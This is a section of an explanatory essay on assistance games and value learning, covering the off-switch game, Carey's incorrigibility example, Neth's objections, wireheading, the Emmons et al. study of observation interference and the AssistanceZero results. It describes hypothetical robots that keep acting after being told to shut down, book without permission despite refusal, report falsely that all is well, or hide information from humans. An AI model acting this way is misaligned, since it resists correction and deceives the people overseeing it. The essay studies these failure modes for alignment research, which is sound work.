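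### When the robot stops deferring

These results assume the robot's beliefs are right. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* gives an example in which a programming error removes the incentive to obey. A safe action is always worth 1. A risky one is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, and the two values are equally likely. In 10% of cases the programmers have made a sign error, so the robot thinks the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Both exceed 1, so it prefers the risky action whatever the human does. When θ is 1, the robot continues even though the human tells it to shut down.

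This happens in 5% of cases and causes an average loss of 2.5. The human can never gain more than 2, so no strategy makes the robot worth having. If engineers hard-code obedience to the shutdown command, the human can order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys, for an expected value of 0.9. But a faulty robot will avoid situations where the button works if it can. Carey notes that a wrong prior over θ causes the same problem as the sign error. The theorem doesn't cover cases in which the designers have made a mistake, which are the cases an off switch is meant for.

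Neth also objects that a robot might not value learning, even without a programming error. The theorem that free information never hurts applies to agents that maximize expected utility and are certain to update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is computationally intractable, so a real machine should give some probability to failing at it, and it can then be rational to refuse information. Designers might also want a machine that gives extra weight to the worst case, and such machines sometimes avoid evidence because it might mislead them. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) extends the theorem to agents that refine their own values. This helps explain why an agent might welcome learning what matters, but the usual guarantee still doesn't cover an agent that can't count on updating correctly.

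Neth's other objection seems to me the more damaging one in practice.

Even an occasional misunderstanding can lead Rob to book without asking. Suppose the hotel is again worth between −10 and 90, and Alice's answer is reversed with probability ε because she misspeaks or Rob mishears. Asking is then worth 40.5 − 41ε, while booking without asking is worth 40, so Rob doesn't ask once ε exceeds about 1.2%.

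Rob may still be willing to listen. But if ε is 2% and Alice refuses, Rob calculates a 16% chance that she really wants the hotel, and the booking is still worth about 2.8 on average, so Rob books anyway. This is sensible if the prior is sensible, but with a strange prior, the same reasoning could lead a machine to ignore justified objections to something irreversible. Neth points out that specifying the right prior over preferences is presumably just as hard as specifying the preferences correctly, which uncertainty was supposed to spare designers from doing. Everitt and Hutter's value reinforcement learner depends on its prior in much the same way.

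### Whether assistance games avoid wireheading

An assistance game has no reward signal of the kind that a reward maximizer would seize. The robot's sensor data is at most evidence about θ, and the robot learns nothing from evidence it has knowingly faked. It also gains nothing by altering the human's tastes, because the payoff depends on the θ drawn at random at the start. Real preferences do change, however, and the model does not account for this.

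The payoff also depends on the state of the world, not on what the human sees. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes an operator whose friend must go into hiding. The system can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend, report that all is well and spend the savings on the operator. An operator who trusts the report might prefer what they observe in the second case, so a system that learned preferences over observations could choose to abandon the friend. In an assistance game with the right payoff function, abandoning the friend has a lower payoff even if the operator never finds out.

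The original definition of an assistance game excludes the delusion box by assuming that both players see the true state and each other's true actions. A real robot would still need the knowledge about sensors that Dewey's value learner needed in P₂, but this knowledge would be part of the robot's model of how its observations arise.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the players see everything, and examines whether an assistant that fully shares the human's goal would ever interfere with what the human sees. An action counts as interference if another action would have had the same effects on the world and the same immediate payoff, but given the human a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if adding noise to the first could produce the second, as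 when a sharp photograph is blurred.

They find three reasons to interfere:

- The assistant may know something that it has no other way to tell. For instance, it could delete the description of a faulty program from a list to warn the human against it. This can be optimal even if the human plays perfectly.
- The assistant may want to learn what the human likes. If it hides the prices of two phones, the human's choice reveals which phone appeals more.
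- The human may choose better with less information.

The last reason follows from the noisy rationality that many learning methods assume. Suppose option A is always better than option B, by 2 on half of days and by 6 on the other half. Someone who doesn't know which kind of day it is sees an average advantage of 4 and picks A 98% of the time, for an average gain of 3.93 over always picking B. Someone who does know picks A only 88% of the time on the days when the advantage is 2, and their average gain across all days is 3.87. The assistant therefore does slightly better by hiding which kind of day it is.

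The incentive to hide things as a way of asking about preferences disappears if the human plays optimally or can tell the assistant what they are. When the assistant hides something as a warning, Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal solution in which its policy as a whole doesn't interfere, even if single actions do. A human who knows the policy can read the deleted description as a message and keep well-calibrated beliefs despite the interference, which is why Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception". But few people know the policy of the software they use, and someone who takes a doctored list at face value is misinformed.

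The assistant interferes for the human's benefit, so this isn't wireheading. But a shared goal doesn't guarantee the human an honest view of the world, and an assistant with a slightly wrong idea of that goal could interfere in the same ways.

### How large a game can be solved

Early assistance games had about ten possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A human has a house in mind and builds it from blocks in a version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, with help from an assistant that doesn't know the plan. Both players gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose 1 for each wrong one.

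PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, did badly. Early in training, an assistant that doesn't know the plan mostly puts blocks in the wrong place, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts the rewards and the human's next moves, and a search algorithm like that of the game-playing program AlphaZero uses these predictions to plan. The researchers tested the assistants on unfamiliar houses with a simulated human:

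| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant's help, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. When the assistant built a wall too high and a player removed one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the rest.

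This is good evidence that uncertainty about a huge number of goals needn't make the game intractable, but it is weaker evidence about safety. The assistant learned to respond to a fixed model of human behaviour, so the two sides didn't work out a joint solution, and its training houces came from the same collection as the test houses. It had no off switch to disable or camera to cover. During training, the simulator calculated rewards from the known plan, so only the finished assistant works without a reward signal. Laidlaw and colleagues hope to train language models this way instead of on people's ratings, which can reward a model for fooling its raters. They would need a comparably good model of what users want and how they behave.

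### Influence or independent discovery

The Berkeley group's 2016 paper resembles the proposals of Dewey and Hibbard, but it cites neither of them, nor Soares. It traces its method to Russell's 1998 paper on inverse reinforcement learning, published ten years before the first AGI conference, and to the algorithms that Andrew Ng and Russell published in 2000. It also cites work by Alan Fern and others on assistants that infer a user's hidden goal. Fern's group treated the user as part of the environment, and the 2016 paper's new step was to make the user a player with a reason to teach.

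Russell knew some of the AGI researchers and their work. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark 2016), which first appeared in 2015, warns that capable agents may seize their reward signals and suggests inverse reinforcement learning as a way to acquire values. It cites Hibbard's AGI-12 paper and thanks Hibbard for feedback, but it doesn't cite Dewey's own 2011 paper. *The Off-Switch Game* also cites Omohundro's paper from the first AGI conference. The mathematics of assistance games has its own origin. At least one of its inventors knew of the earlier ideas, but nothing in these documents shows that he borrowed from them.

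Hibbard made the comparison in 2019, after Russell published *Human Compatible*. Russell's three principles are that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what they are, and that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. Hibbard matches each principle to the AGI-12 design and calls the agreement a form of vindication for a paper that had been "largely forgotten". He concedes that the paper didn't refer to research on inverse reinforcement learning.

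Hibbard's proposal matches Russell's first principle closely, but it matches the second less closely than Hibbard suggests. His first-stage agent settles on a single best model of the world before the second-stage agent acts, so the second agent has little reason to ask questions or wait for permission. Russell's machine is still uncertain while it acts, and the argument for deference depends on that uncertainty. On the third principle, both learn from watching people, but Hibbard's agent then interviews its models of them instead of inferring what they want directly from their choices.

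Dewey's idea reached later alignment research mainly under the name "value learning". LessWrong's entry on value learning credits Dewey with the proposal and points to a longer discussion in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which the Berkeley paper does cite. Soares's report made value learning part of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's research agenda. In the 2015 version, Soares asks how a machine could learn "what to value" and cites Bostrom but not Dewey. Sotala names both Dewey and Soares as sources for the problem.

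Soares also brought together several of the early difficulties. One is that a system trained on labelled examples of good and bad outcomes might learn to value anything that looks like a happy person, and fill the world with animatronic figures. To avoid this, it would need to notice that its examples left unclear whether such figures count, and ask. Soares also included de Blanc's problem and the incentive to stop learning.
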